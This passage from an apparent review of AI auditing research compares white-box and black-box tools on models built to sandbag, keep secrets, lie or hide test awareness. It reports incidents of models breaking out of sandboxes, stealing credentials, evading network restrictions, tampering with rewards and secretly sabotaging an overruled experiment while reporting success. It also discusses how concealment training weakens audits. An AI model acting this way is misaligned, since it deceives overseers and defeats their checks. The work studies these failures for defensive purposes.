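Black-box methods also benefit from a reference model. In a comment on the Arcadia Alignment note, a team of independent researchers described a tool that has the organism continue many text openings, then selects the continuations that are likely under the organism but unlikely under a trusted reference model. They reported that an auditor with this tool detects the quirk in 73 percent of AuditBench runs on average, more than with any other tool tested, and in nearly all runs on the document-trained organisms. These are their own figures, from an unfinished manuscript. They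 cautioned that the score could mislead because the tool works by surfacing leaked training data, which a truly deceptive model would not contain.

### Small models and harmless quirks

The matched comparison used only models with about a billion parameters, which are probably too small for sophisticated behavior such as deliberate deception. The quirks are harmless and concern concrete subjects, which suits tools that bring up subject words. A larger model might also store a planted quirk differently. Nutter and colleagues found that ordinary document training still did some damage in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, but they studied only one quirk in one training run and did not test auditing tools on that model.

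The study also holds strength fixed for each quirk, so it can show that the recipe matters at a given strength, but not how much a tool improves when the same quirk appears twice as often. The submarine organisms, at around 80 percent, were generally easier to read than the Italian-food ones, at around 12 percent, as one would expect if strength helps, but the two quirks also differ in many other ways. Szablewski and colleagues suggest training each quirk at several matched levels to measure the effect of strength.

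## Whether deliberate concealment favors reading a model's internals

The view that current tests understate how useful white-box tools are predicts that these tools will outperform others once a model hides its behavior well. Szablewski and colleagues' results provide little evidence for or against this view, because none of the seven recipes they compared included concealment training. Whether the prediction holds depends on what the model is hiding from.

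### Hidden from what

A model hides from questioning if it neither admits to its behavior nor reveals it when an auditor probes for it. This should weaken plain chat, prefilling and automated probing such as Petri. It should not affect data search, which doesn't query the model, or tools that read activations, as long as the behavior is active inside the model at the time. Many organisms don't admit to their behavior but still show it. AuditBench organisms rarely confess, but the one that flatters every user still does so under audit, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that the investigator agent reliably identified quirks that show in behavior like this with chat alone.

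A model's behavior is hard to find by searching its training data if no text there states it. This is nearly the case for test models trained on example conversations and for the student models that learned only from a teacher model's answers. Keyword and semantic search should work less well on these models, and so should text completion, which works best when the model has documents to reproduce. Questioning the models should work almost as well as before. Activation readers might work less well if their earlier success depended on the training documents.

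*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that training can also hide a behavior from tools that read activations. The rules of the paper's own experiment forbade this kind of training.

The argument for white-box tools therefore applies to models that conceal information when questioned but not from tools that read their activations. Concealment in such a model should lower black-box scores but leave white-box scores about the same.

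### Models that underperform on purpose

Developers decide which safeguards a model needs partly by testing whether it can do dangerous things. A model that deliberately underperforms on those tests, which researchers call sandbagging, could end up with too few safeguards. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, ran a game to test whether auditors could detect this. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of the same size had to identify which ones were sandbagging and on which tests.

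Two of the five models were sandbaggers. The red team password-locked both so it could use the password to prove that they still had their full ability. Cedar underperformed on almost every test, and Oak only on hacking challenges. Both began as Llama 3.3 70B and learned to imitate a much smaller Llama whenever the password was missing, so their mistakes resembled a weak model's genuine mistakes. When asked how many musical instruments were in a list, Cedar answered 11, the correct number, with the password and 8 without it. The small Llama answered 6.

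The other three models were harmless, but the red team had trained odd habits into two of them. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple switched languages in the middle of its reasoning. The work on activation traces had shown that it is easy to tell when a model has been fine-tuned, so the red team added these habits partly to keep the blue team from winning that way. Yew was a copy of the small Llama with extra layers that did nothing except make it look like a bigger model.

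In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use deception probes. In the second phase, it had 80 more hours and could also train the models. To win, it had to assign each sandbagger at least a 90 percent probability of sandbagging and each harmless model at most 50 percent.

| Model | Truth | Blue team's probability, phase one | Phase two |
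|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags broadly | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The blue team was right about one model in the first phase and two in the second. In its first report, it concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its probabilities because of the rule for winning, but the direction of the errors is clear enough.

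The blue team trained linear deception probes on the model's activations after telling it to play an honest or a dishonest character. On Cedar, the probe scores were high across many tests. Later analysis showed that they were higher without the password than with it, even after accounting for whether Cedar had answered correctly. Nothing in Cedar's transcripts looked suspicious, and prompting improved its performance less than it did for some harmless models. This pattern fits the case for white-box tools. The blue team had the probe results during the game but did not trust them enough to act on them.

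With Oak, by contrast, black-box methods were more useful than probes. Its probe scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when it had the password, but one of the blue team's prompts raised its score on the hacking challenges by 8 points. The team rated sandbagging on that test 75 percent likely. This was a weak success for black-box methods, because the same kind of evidence had convinced the team that three harmless models were sandbagging. Still, the more useful kind of tool differed between two model organisms that had the same base model and had learned to imitate the same smaller model.

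Several features of the recipe could explain the difference. Cedar sandbagged everywhere, which gave the probes many chances to detect it. The probes had learned to recognize false statements, but a model can fail a hacking challenge without stating anything false. Oak shared Baobab's double negatives, which set off the probes whether or not the model was sandbagging.

How the models were built also affected how well the black-box methods worked. In a trial game, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers by reading transcripts, became moderately suspicious of the other after trying prompts, and accused no harmless model. Those sandbaggers had learned from the outputs of a model that was instructed to underperform and sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes, and the harmless models had no distracting habits. A team that had played only the trial game would have rated transcript analysis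 highly.

Once the blue team could train the models, its best method was to fine-tune each one on a single correct solution and see how much it improved. Cedar improved so much that the team changed its mind about it. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking challenges, but later analysis found that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points. The password raised that score by only 13 points, so the method would have exaggerated the sandbagging. Harmless models improved too, with Baobab gaining 10 points on difficult science questions. Fine-tuning requires the model's weights but doesn't involve interpreting them. Taylor and colleagues warn that it may work less well on a model that underperforms for its own reasons, because a password-locked model may be easier to unlock.

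The team also tried SAEs after the game, when they already knew the answers. Both sandbaggers had active features for programming errors, hedging and refusal. But ordinary Llama's strongest feature on the same tests concerned refusing unethical requests, which an auditor could easily have taken as a sign of sandbagging. The team remained divided on whether SAEs would have helped. With one blue team and ten models over both games, the study is too small to estimate detection rates for any tool.

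### Models that keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared the two kinds of tool more directly. They trained three sorts of organism to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it:

- The Taboo model plays the word game described earlier, with a secret word such as "gold".
- The side-constraint model follows an instruction that the prompt contains in an encoded form, such as to reply in three sentences, and never reveals what it decoded.
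- The user-gender model answers questions as if it knew that the user was a woman (or, in another version, a man) and denies knowing.

Keyword search would also miss the secrets of the Taboo and user-gender models, because their training data never states them and the models had to infer them from examples. But an auditor who read the 300 Taboo conversations would probably guess the word from the hints.

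A small language model acted as the auditor. It was told what sort of secret to look for and given the output of one tool at a time. When prompts pressed the side-constraint and user-gender models to reveal their secrets, the auditor found the answer more than 90 percent of the time with prefilling or user persona sampling. The logit lens and SAEs also beat a baseline in which the auditor had only the conversation, but by less. On the Taboo model, almost nothing worked at first because training had strongly suppressed the secret word in English. Prefilling did notably better when the researchers asked for the word in another language.

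Black-box tools did better on models trained to resist questioning. Cywiński and colleagues attribute the weaker white-box results to refusals. A model can refuse to name its secret without representing it internally, so on many of these prompts there was little to read. On ordinary prompts, where the model was using its knowledge, the white-box tools clearly helped the auditor in most settings. The same readings from the model before fine-tuning gave almost no help, so the signal came from the planted secret. The researchers tried the black-box tools only on prompts that pressed for the secret, so they compared the two kinds of tool only where activation readers had the least to read.

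The recipe probably also helped the black-box tools because its concealment training taught the assistant to refuse, and both winning techniques avoid the assistant's normal way of starting a reply. The AuditBench organisms were also trained to resist forced openings, and on them only scaffolded prefilling beat chat. An auditor who doesn't know there is a secret word also wouldn't know to begin a reply with "My secret is:".

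In a first draft of the study, Cywiński and colleagues had trained the Taboo and user-gender models only on data related to the secrets. This biased the models' activations toward the secret and made white-box tools "unrealistically effective" on the Taboo model. They then added ten times as much unrelated chat data. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, had found both white-box and black-box tools effective on an earlier Taboo model. A model that refuses every question can still be badly suited to testing interpretability tools, because refusal training does not remove the bias that narrow training data leaves in its activations.

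### Models that lie

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) was a broader comparison that also favored simple methods. It used five settings in which Claude models state things they seem to know are false. Three involved models fine-tuned to lie or conceal something, including the model with a hidden objective from Anthropic's 2025 game. In the other two, the prompt led an unmodified Claude to lie.

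The team scored lie detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Showing the model its own answers and asking whether they contained falsehoods scored 0.82 on average. The best method, which first fine-tuned the model on unrelated examples of honesty, reached 0.88. Steering the model toward honesty before asking scored 0.54. The team stopped pursuing truth probes after poor early results in two settings.

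The way the models were trained partly explains the advantage of asking. Wang and colleagues trained them to tell particular lies but not to defend them everywhere, so a model that lied in one conversation could still spot the lie when shown the transcript in another. Asking would lose its advantage with a model that kept up its story. Wang and colleagues put little effort into building such a model, and they warn against concluding that probes and steering are useless for auditing. In one setting, an unmodified Claude gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions that implied harmful intent, and a single SAE feature for correct answers was a perfect lie detector. That result came from a smaller Claude model than the one in their main tests.

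A more basic problem, according to *Did you lie?* by Cooney, Africa and Irving, is that many model organisms trained to lie do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. If a probe finds no sign of deception in such a model, the model may not have been deceptive. Even good detectors can do worse on types of lie they were not trained on. In experiments described on Anthropic's alignment blog, detectors fine-tuned on open-weight models' own lies scored 0.95 on familiar types of lie but only about 0.70 to 0.75 on types left out of training.

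### A model that doesn't mention being tested

Language models sometimes remark in their reasoning that a prompt looks like a test. Companies count these remarks because a model may behave better when it knows it is being tested. But a falling count could mean either that a model recognizes fewer tests or that it mentions them less often. Claude Opus 4.6 recognized 45.5 percent of tests when the UK AI Security Institute asked it afterward, compared with 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. However, it raised the subject unprompted in 2.3 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent for Opus 4.5.

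Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) built a model to test whether interpretability tools could detect when a model recognizes a test without saying so, in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents about a fictional model family that puts a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it thinks it is being evaluated. They then used supervised fine-tuning and DPO to stop it from discussing tests in its reasoning, while keeping the sign in the answer. Researchers can use the sign to label each conversation by whether the model thought it was being evaluated.

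The organism produced the sign on nearly all questions from a standard multiple-choice exam and on 15 percent of real user conversations. When the system prompt stated that the conversation was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1 percent everywhere. The original Qwen often writes that a question looks like a test item, and the organism tended to produce the sign on the same prompts (rank correlation 0.42). It did not respond to the other cue Qwen mentions, suspicion about the intent behind a request (the correlation was slightly negative).

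Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. They used ten linear probes, activation oracles and the Jacobian lens, a newer relative of the logit lens. The logit lens skips the layers after the one it reads, and the Jacobian lens replaces them with a fixed matrix that approximates their average effect:

logit lens: W · h  Jacobian lens: W · J · h

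Here h is the activation, J is the average effect of the remaining layers, and W converts the result into scores for words. The researchers compared the scores for words related to evaluation with the scores for words related to deployment. They built all the tools on the original Qwen, so none could have learned what the sign means. The table gives the AUROC for the best version of each tool just before the model starts reasoning.

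| Prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real user conversations | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning problems | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

The Jacobian lens did slightly better than the other two tools, but none was reliable. On Triggers, one of two sets built to study evaluation awareness, all three performed close to chance. Even these scores overstate the tools' performance, because the researchers picked the best of many versions after seeing the results. The reasoning problems are also suspect, since the first word of the prompt alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.97. Without those problems, the medians fall to 0.53 for the probe, 0.66 for the Jacobian lens and 0.56 for the oracle.

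The study did not test a black-box method for comparison, so it cannot show that questioning would have done better. But the rule isn't well hidden from questioning, because the model's answers revealed knowledge of it when the researchers asked. An auditor with the training data could also find the rule in the documents. Training hid the model's recognition of tests only from someone reading its reasoning, yet methods that read its activations still did poorly.

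One possible reason is that the sign is an imperfect label. If the model internally recognizes a harmful request as a test but doesn't produce the sign, a probe that detects this is scored as wrong. The tools may also fit the organism less well than they fit the original Qwen. Still, the tools did capture something related to evaluation. Adding one probe's direction to the model's activations raised the rate of the sign on a set of harmful requests from 5 to 41 percent, although the same probe did no better than chance at predicting the sign on three of the four prompt sets. A direction can therefore influence a behavior without predicting when it will occur. Donnelly and colleagues consider this an easy test, since the cues are obvious and the model announces its recognition in its own way. They also note that they tested only one organism, built with one recipe.

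### Why training against confession also weakened the white-box tools

AuditBench comes closest to a controlled test, because its test models share quirks and planting methods but differ in how strongly they were trained not to confess. When document-trained models had the milder concealment training, the five white-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 percent with chat alone to 46.9 percent. With the stronger training, the average with white-box tools was 3.5 percentage points below chat alone, while scaffolded text completion, the best black-box tool, fell only from 86.6 to 82.6 percent. These results are the opposite of what we would expect if concealment favored white-box tools, although text completion could draw on the documents about the quirk used in training.

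The concealment training targeted only what the organisms write. Sheshadri and colleagues froze the weights that carried the quirk and trained a separate adapter on top, so the planted behavior was still in the model. Part of the five tools' average shortfall against chat comes from one tool, which steers the model toward honesty. Across all organisms it scored 22.3 percent, against 35.5 percent for chat, a gap that lowers the five-tool average by 2.6 points. If the gap was about as large on the organisms trained to conceal, the other four tools together did roughly as well as chat, and the finding to explain is that their gains disappeared.

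The explanation that Cywiński and colleagues gave for refusals may apply here. The AuditBench SAE, logit lens and activation oracle tools all read activations on generic prompts. A model that has learned to answer such prompts blandly may not activate its quirk on them, and better training would make the bland answers more automatic. If so, the tools read the activations while the quirk was inactive, and they should regain their performance on prompts that bring it out. An auditor who doesn't know the quirk would have to find such a prompt first, which is much of the work of questioning a model.

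The white-box scores also depend on the agent's questioning of the model. In the cases that Sheshadri and colleagues describe in detail, a tool gave the agent a lead, which the agent then confirmed by questioning the model. For instance, the SAE output on the regulation quirk pointed to AI governance, and the agent went on to ask about AI policy. The same lead is harder to turn into a correct guess if the model reveals less when questioned. Models steered toward honesty also often reported faults they did not have, and the agent lost time investigating them.

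A less interesting possibility is that the researchers had tuned their tools to the easier organisms. They chose settings and filters on 12 organisms, all with the milder concealment training, and the regulation quirk was among them. That could make any tool, white-box or not, look somewhat better on those organisms than on the harder ones.

Researchers could separate these explanations by scoring each tool's output directly, without an agent, on organisms with both levels of concealment training. Each test would run once on generic prompts and once on prompts that bring out the quirk. If the outputs are equally informative at both levels, the loss comes from the agent's questioning. If they get worse only on generic prompts, the tools are being applied to the wrong prompts. If they get worse on both kinds of prompt, concealment training has changed the model's internals enough to hide the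 quirk from the tools, and white-box tools would have no special advantage against a model that conceals well.

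## What audits show about behaviors nobody planted

Suppose an auditor runs a tool on a model in which nobody has planted anything and reports three bad behaviors. Colleagues can count the false alarms by trying to reproduce each behavior, but they can't count the behaviors the tool missed, because nobody has a complete list. If all three are real, the tool found 75 percent of the bad behaviors if the model has four, and 10 percent if it has thirty.

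Some researchers test an audit on planted behaviors and assume that the result carries over to behaviors nobody planted. Treutlein and colleagues, for example, take their success with planted saboteurs as a sign that Anthropic's audit would detect current Claude models openly trying to sabotage the company. Whether such results carry over is disputed, so other researchers have looked for tests that use ordinary models. Some start from a behavior people have already noticed and ask whether a tool helps explain it. Some use a tool to predict how an edit to the prompt would change the model's answers, then make the edit to test the prediction. Others compare two released versions of a model and check whether the differences they find also appear on new prompts.

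### Predicting the effect of an edited prompt

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built CHIVE, a pipeline that finds odd behavior in ordinary models and tests explanations for it. It runs a model 30 times on each of 4,714 prompts, most of them from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the replies and flags unexpected behavior. An agent then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, samples new replies after each edit, and measures how often the behavior still appears.

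In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B explained a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function adds min to a random number below max, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a value from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 replies, usually saying it ends at 9. The parameter names caused the mistake. When the agent renamed them a and b and changed nothing else, Gemma made it in only 1 of 30 replies.

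Each such experiment yields a claim that a particular edit changes how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues counted a claim as true if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 points and false if it moved it by 15 or less. Even the false claims are at least somewhat plausible, because each comes from an explanation the agent thought worth testing.

A predictor model then reads the original transcript and a claim, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. Some predictors can also make up to five calls to a white-box tool (an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or an SAE). The tools can only read Gemma's activations, because a predictor that could change the prompt or the activations would be running the experiment, or something close to it, instead of predicting the result. The table gives the AUROC for 1,294 claims about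 Gemma.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result was the same when the model under study was Qwen3-8B or a reasoning model. Poor scaffolding may explain some of the weak white-box scores on AuditBench, so the team tried to rule it out here. They varied the number of tool calls and the amount of output per call, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving each tool's prompts and settings. None of this improved the predictions, though the team says better scaffolding might.

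The tools did influence the predictors' answers. Opus changed its yes-or-no answer on 8 to 16 percent of claims, depending on the tool and on whether the claim was true, but corrections and new errors roughly canceled out. In one case where the tool helped, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The proposed edit added that the chatbot must answer in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions of Gemma's activations contained nothing about which models can generate text, so the predictor correctly judged that the edit would make no difference.

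In another case the tool misled the predictor. A user asked about streamers on the site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma filled in "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default value for an unrelated function. The tool's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the prediction was that changing the default would not change the behavior. Changing it eliminated the behavior. Without the tool, the predictor had traced "xqc" to the default value.

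The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature of the prompt and the behavior, but they included the causal link between the two for only 3 of 479 true claims. Karvonen and colleagues think this is why the same kinds of tools do better on planted quirks. With a Taboo model, an auditor can look for concepts that are active when the reply begins but appear nowhere in the conversation, and one of them will often be the secret word. When Gemma misreads a function because of its parameter names, those names are already in the prompt, so finding them in the activations gives the auditor little new information.

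This is the most direct evidence that success on planted behaviors may not carry over to unplanted ones, but the comparison changes the task as well as the model. An AuditBench agent has to discover a hidden habit, whereas a CHIVE predictor sees the behavior and has to say what in the prompt caused it. The pipeline kept only behaviors that appeared in at least 30 percent of replies and that an edit to the prompt could change. If training made a model slant every summary, the agent would find no such edit. The study also included no black-box tools, so it shows that the advantage of white-box tools over plain reading disappeared, but not that questioning the model works better than white-box tools.

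Some researchers defend these tools as a source of ideas for auditors to check by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four examples from the Transformer Circuits Thread study of natural-language autoencoders, in which the tool had suggested the cause of a model's behavior. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its fine-tuning data paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. They described each behavior to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, whose training data predates that study, and asked for five guesses at its cause. The tool's answer was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts for every combination of model and behavior.

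The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which might have helped the models guess. Even so, a tool that suggests an idea the auditor would have had anyway adds little unless it also helps the auditor tell the right idea from the wrong ones, which is the skill CHIVE measures. Karvonen and colleagues still expect the tools to be useful for scanning many transcripts and for guessing a model organism's quirk.

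### Differences between released models

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two methods for finding differences between models using only their answers to the same 1,000 WildChat prompts. In the simpler method, a language model notes how each pair of answers differs, and the pipeline groups similar notes and summarizes each group as a claim, such as "one model uses more tables." In the other, a separate "reader" model processes all the answers, and an SAE on that reader picks out features that are active more often for one model's answers than the other's. The SAE never sees the activations of the models being compared, so both methods are black-box by the usual definition.

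The team checked each claim on 500 new pairs of answers and scored it in two ways:

frequency = pairs in which the behavior appears / all pairs

accuracy = pairs in which the claim names the right model / pairs in which the behavior appears

Earlier work combined how often a claim applies and how often it is right when it applies into a single number, the difference in how often the two models show the behavior. Very different claims can therefore get the same score. A claim that applies to 4 percent of pairs and is always right scores 4 points. So does a claim that applies to every pair and is right 52 percent of the time, because 52 minus 48 is 4.

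Two of the three tests used model organisms. One had been trained on risky financial advice, and both methods detected that it gave harmful advice. This claim had an accuracy of 100 percent but a frequency of 3.4 percent, or 17 of the 500 pairs. The simpler method also detected that the organism's answers were far shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. Cywiński and colleagues had trained the other organism to assume that the user is a woman. Both methods missed this assumption and instead found side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed answers.

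The third test compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in which nobody had planted anything. Both methods found undocumented changes in style, which the team confirmed by counting. The share of answers with tables rose from 0.7 to 13.9 percent, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2 to 11.1 percent. The SAE method described the first change as more pipe and hyphen characters, while the simpler method described the newer version as using tables. Across all three tests, the two methods were about equally accurate, and the simpler one gave more general descriptions.

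Kempf and colleagues point out that they cannot tell from their scores whether real differences went undetected. This could easily happen with the user-gender organism, because few of the WildChat prompts gave the model a reason to reveal its assumption. With two ordinary models, nobody would have known that a difference had been missed. The team thinks access to the model's internals could plausibly have exposed the assumption, which fits the earlier finding that white-box tools helped on this kind of model when it was answering ordinary prompts. It is less clear that comparing internals would help with two released models, because broad chat training leaves little or no readable trace in the activation differences.

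### Training that nobody meant to cause misalignment

Integrated training approximates natural emergence by mixing a chosen quirk into a model's original training data. In other experiments, researchers choose the training but not the quirk, and the broad behavior that results is not in the data.

Emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow narrow training, is the best-studied case. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law or car maintenance. When a user who needed money quickly asked for ideas, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

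To find what had changed inside the models, the team used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. They ran the models on 44 prompts known to bring out the misbehavior and kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen the most. Then they steered the original GPT-4o with each one and kept the ten that most strongly caused misalignment. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, is normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original model misaligned, while subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Its activity also separated every misaligned model they studied from every aligned one.

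Wang and colleagues already knew about the misalignment, though, and had prompts that elicited it and a grader that recognized it, so the tool did not discover it. They call this "a relatively straightforward auditing scenario". They also expected the narrow training to make misaligned features one of the most prominent changes in the model, and critics object to planted quirks for the same reason.

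Their closest approach to a blind test was to rank the features by their activity on the fine-tuning data, without the 44 prompts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, but an auditor would have had to recognize them there. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) suggests that this is difficult. The researchers sorted by hand the features that misalignment training had changed the most, and the majority related to things like conversation structure or particular tokens. Features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play did stand out in every model, but the researchers were looking for an explanation of misalignment they had induced themselves.

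*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the relevant persona from the model before any misalignment training, and argues that the persona is a pre-existing cause of the misalignment and not just a description of the result. If that is right, auditors could prepare a detector without starting from a misaligned model, then apply it to each new version. The detector would only find misalignment that works through a persona they had thought to extract.

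The strongest result in favor of white-box tools is an early warning of misalignment. Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into good ones in different proportions. The misalignment tests found nothing until 25 percent of the health advice, or 75 percent of the code, was bad, but the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active at 5 percent. The feature was also more active in a GPT-4o model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored 0 percent on the same tests. Other behavioral tests did show that this model had become more deceptive. The team had also chosen the feature by studying models whose misalignment was already obvious.

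Cheating of this kind, known as reward hacking, can also arise without examples in the training data. During reinforcement learning, a model may learn that ending a program before the tests run counts as passing them. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) reported that models that learned such tricks in Anthropic's real coding environments went on to misbehave in other ways, including sabotaging safety research.

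Nobody planted the misbehavior, but the models had help in learning to cheat. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom rebuilt Anthropic's experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. They describe two versions of the original. In one, the prompt explained the tricks for cheating, and in the other, the model had trained on synthetic documents that described them. Anthropic also varied how much ordinary text it mixed with the documents. Its default documents neither stressed nor played down a link between cheating and misalignment, so they taught the model the tricks without planting the misbehavior that followed.

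In the replication, the open models usually learned to cheat, but their misalignment was inconsistent. After training on the documents, one 7-billion-parameter OLMo model framed a human colleague for misconduct in 65 percent of runs of a test that gave it a motive, but misbehaved in only 4 percent of runs of a test that gave it a reason to disrupt a monitoring system. For two of the four models, training on the documents increased misalignment before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not seen in its own model.

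Training on documents can also change the effects of later training. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in training environments. The model adopted this opinion and defended it in debate. The team hoped it could then learn to cheat without becoming misaligned in general, but it ended up more misaligned, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without the documents. The model's stated beliefs were therefore a poor guide to its behavior after further training. Two misaligned reward hackers can also differ because of how they were built, even though nobody trained either one to be misaligned.

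Of these experiments, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a real accident. The researchers trained an Opus-sized Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's production environments that the company knew were hackable. In simulated cyberattack exercises, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside companies to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never made such an attack. It also tampered with its own reward, but it seemed aligned in evaluations that had no clear grader to satisfy.

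The published takeaways include that normal behavioral evaluations hardly reveal this model's misalignment, and that auditors will need new techniques, perhaps based on interpretability. This partly supports the view that current tests make white-box tools look less useful than they are. But the model's written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader, so an auditor with the right scenario could learn a good deal by reading it. The standard evaluations failed because they didn't include such scenarios, and an activation reader applied to the same prompts might have found nothing either.

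### Which tool came first

Published audits and incident reports are another kind of evidence because they sometimes describe how a behavior was discovered. A few cases are clear enough to list.

| Behavior | How it came to light | What researchers used to confirm or explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A GPT-4o model without safety training recommended suicide to users with everyday problems | Graded answers to test prompts | Further fine-tuning experiments |
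| Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly disabled an experiment it had objected to | Simulations with Petri, the automated auditor | Human reading of transcripts, repeated runs |
| Claude Mythos Preview got around network restrictions during training | Summaries of training transcripts | A matching escape in the automated behavioral audit |
| A model answered an English prompt in Russian | The answer itself | A natural-language autoencoder |
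| OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face | Disclosure by Hugging Face | Investigations by OpenAI and METR |

In the study of persona features, the GPT-4o model scored 7 percent on the misalignment tests before the team fine-tuned it, and about half of its misaligned answers recommended suicide. Wang and colleagues had not known about this behavior and think it was probably a side effect of training the model to answer every request.

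In a simulation by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, 2026), Gemini worked on a fictional project to remove a model's internal representations of introspection, and its objections had been overruled. In one run it replaced the data file for the procedure with zeros, reported that the job had completed successfully, and admitted the change only when a colleague asked directly. It intervened covertly in 11 of 20 runs. Ten of the other eleven models never did, and Kimi K2.6 did so once. To judge why Gemini acted this way, the team read its reasoning and compared similar runs.

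Anthropic used language models to summarize several hundred thousand training transcripts from Mythos Preview, according to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the model's system card (Anthropic's report on its testing). Attempts to get around network restrictions appeared in about 0.05 percent of the transcripts. An auditor who read 1,000 transcripts chosen at random would have had a 61 percent chance of seeing no attempts. The behavioral audit separately found a similar escape, so either method could have been enough to reveal the behavior.

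No auditing tool flagged the attack on Hugging Face before the company disclosed it on July 16, 2026. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents, which had been taking part in a cyber evaluation, were probably responsible. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, then examined the agents' behavior and reasoning and concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

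In the list, white-box tools served only to explain one behavior, the answer in Russian. Anthropic uses them more widely than this suggests. Its researchers used natural-language autoencoders in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and its system cards report what white-box tools show about whether a model recognized a test without saying so or was thinking about its grader. But auditors suspect these things before they start, so the tools usually support an existing suspicion. Recent cards also include claims such as that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". These claims are often based on activations recorded after the model had acted.

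In a blog post on CHIVE, Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of these case studies don't report what a reader would have concluded from the transcript alone, so we can't tell how much the tool added. They also note that a claim about what the model believed usually implies a prediction. For example, the claim that the model thought the bypass was legitimate suggests that it would not have gone ahead if it had thought otherwise. CHIVE tests predictions of this general kind, and the tools did not improve them. The team still considers the tools a valuable source of evidence about internal states, but for now would treat causal claims based on them as "suggestive evidence."

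The list doesn't show that black-box tools work best. Companies run behavioral tests and transcript searches on a huge scale but apply activation readers mostly to episodes that already look suspicious, so activation readers can hardly ever be the first to find a behavior. The search method also affects which behaviors auditors find. Lynch and colleagues deliberately looked for striking failures and adjusted their scenarios to a few models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they warn against ranking models by the results. A strange activation that never leads to visible misconduct is hard to confirm, so reports are less likely to present it as an established behavior, and a model that hid its goals from every tool would not be on the list.

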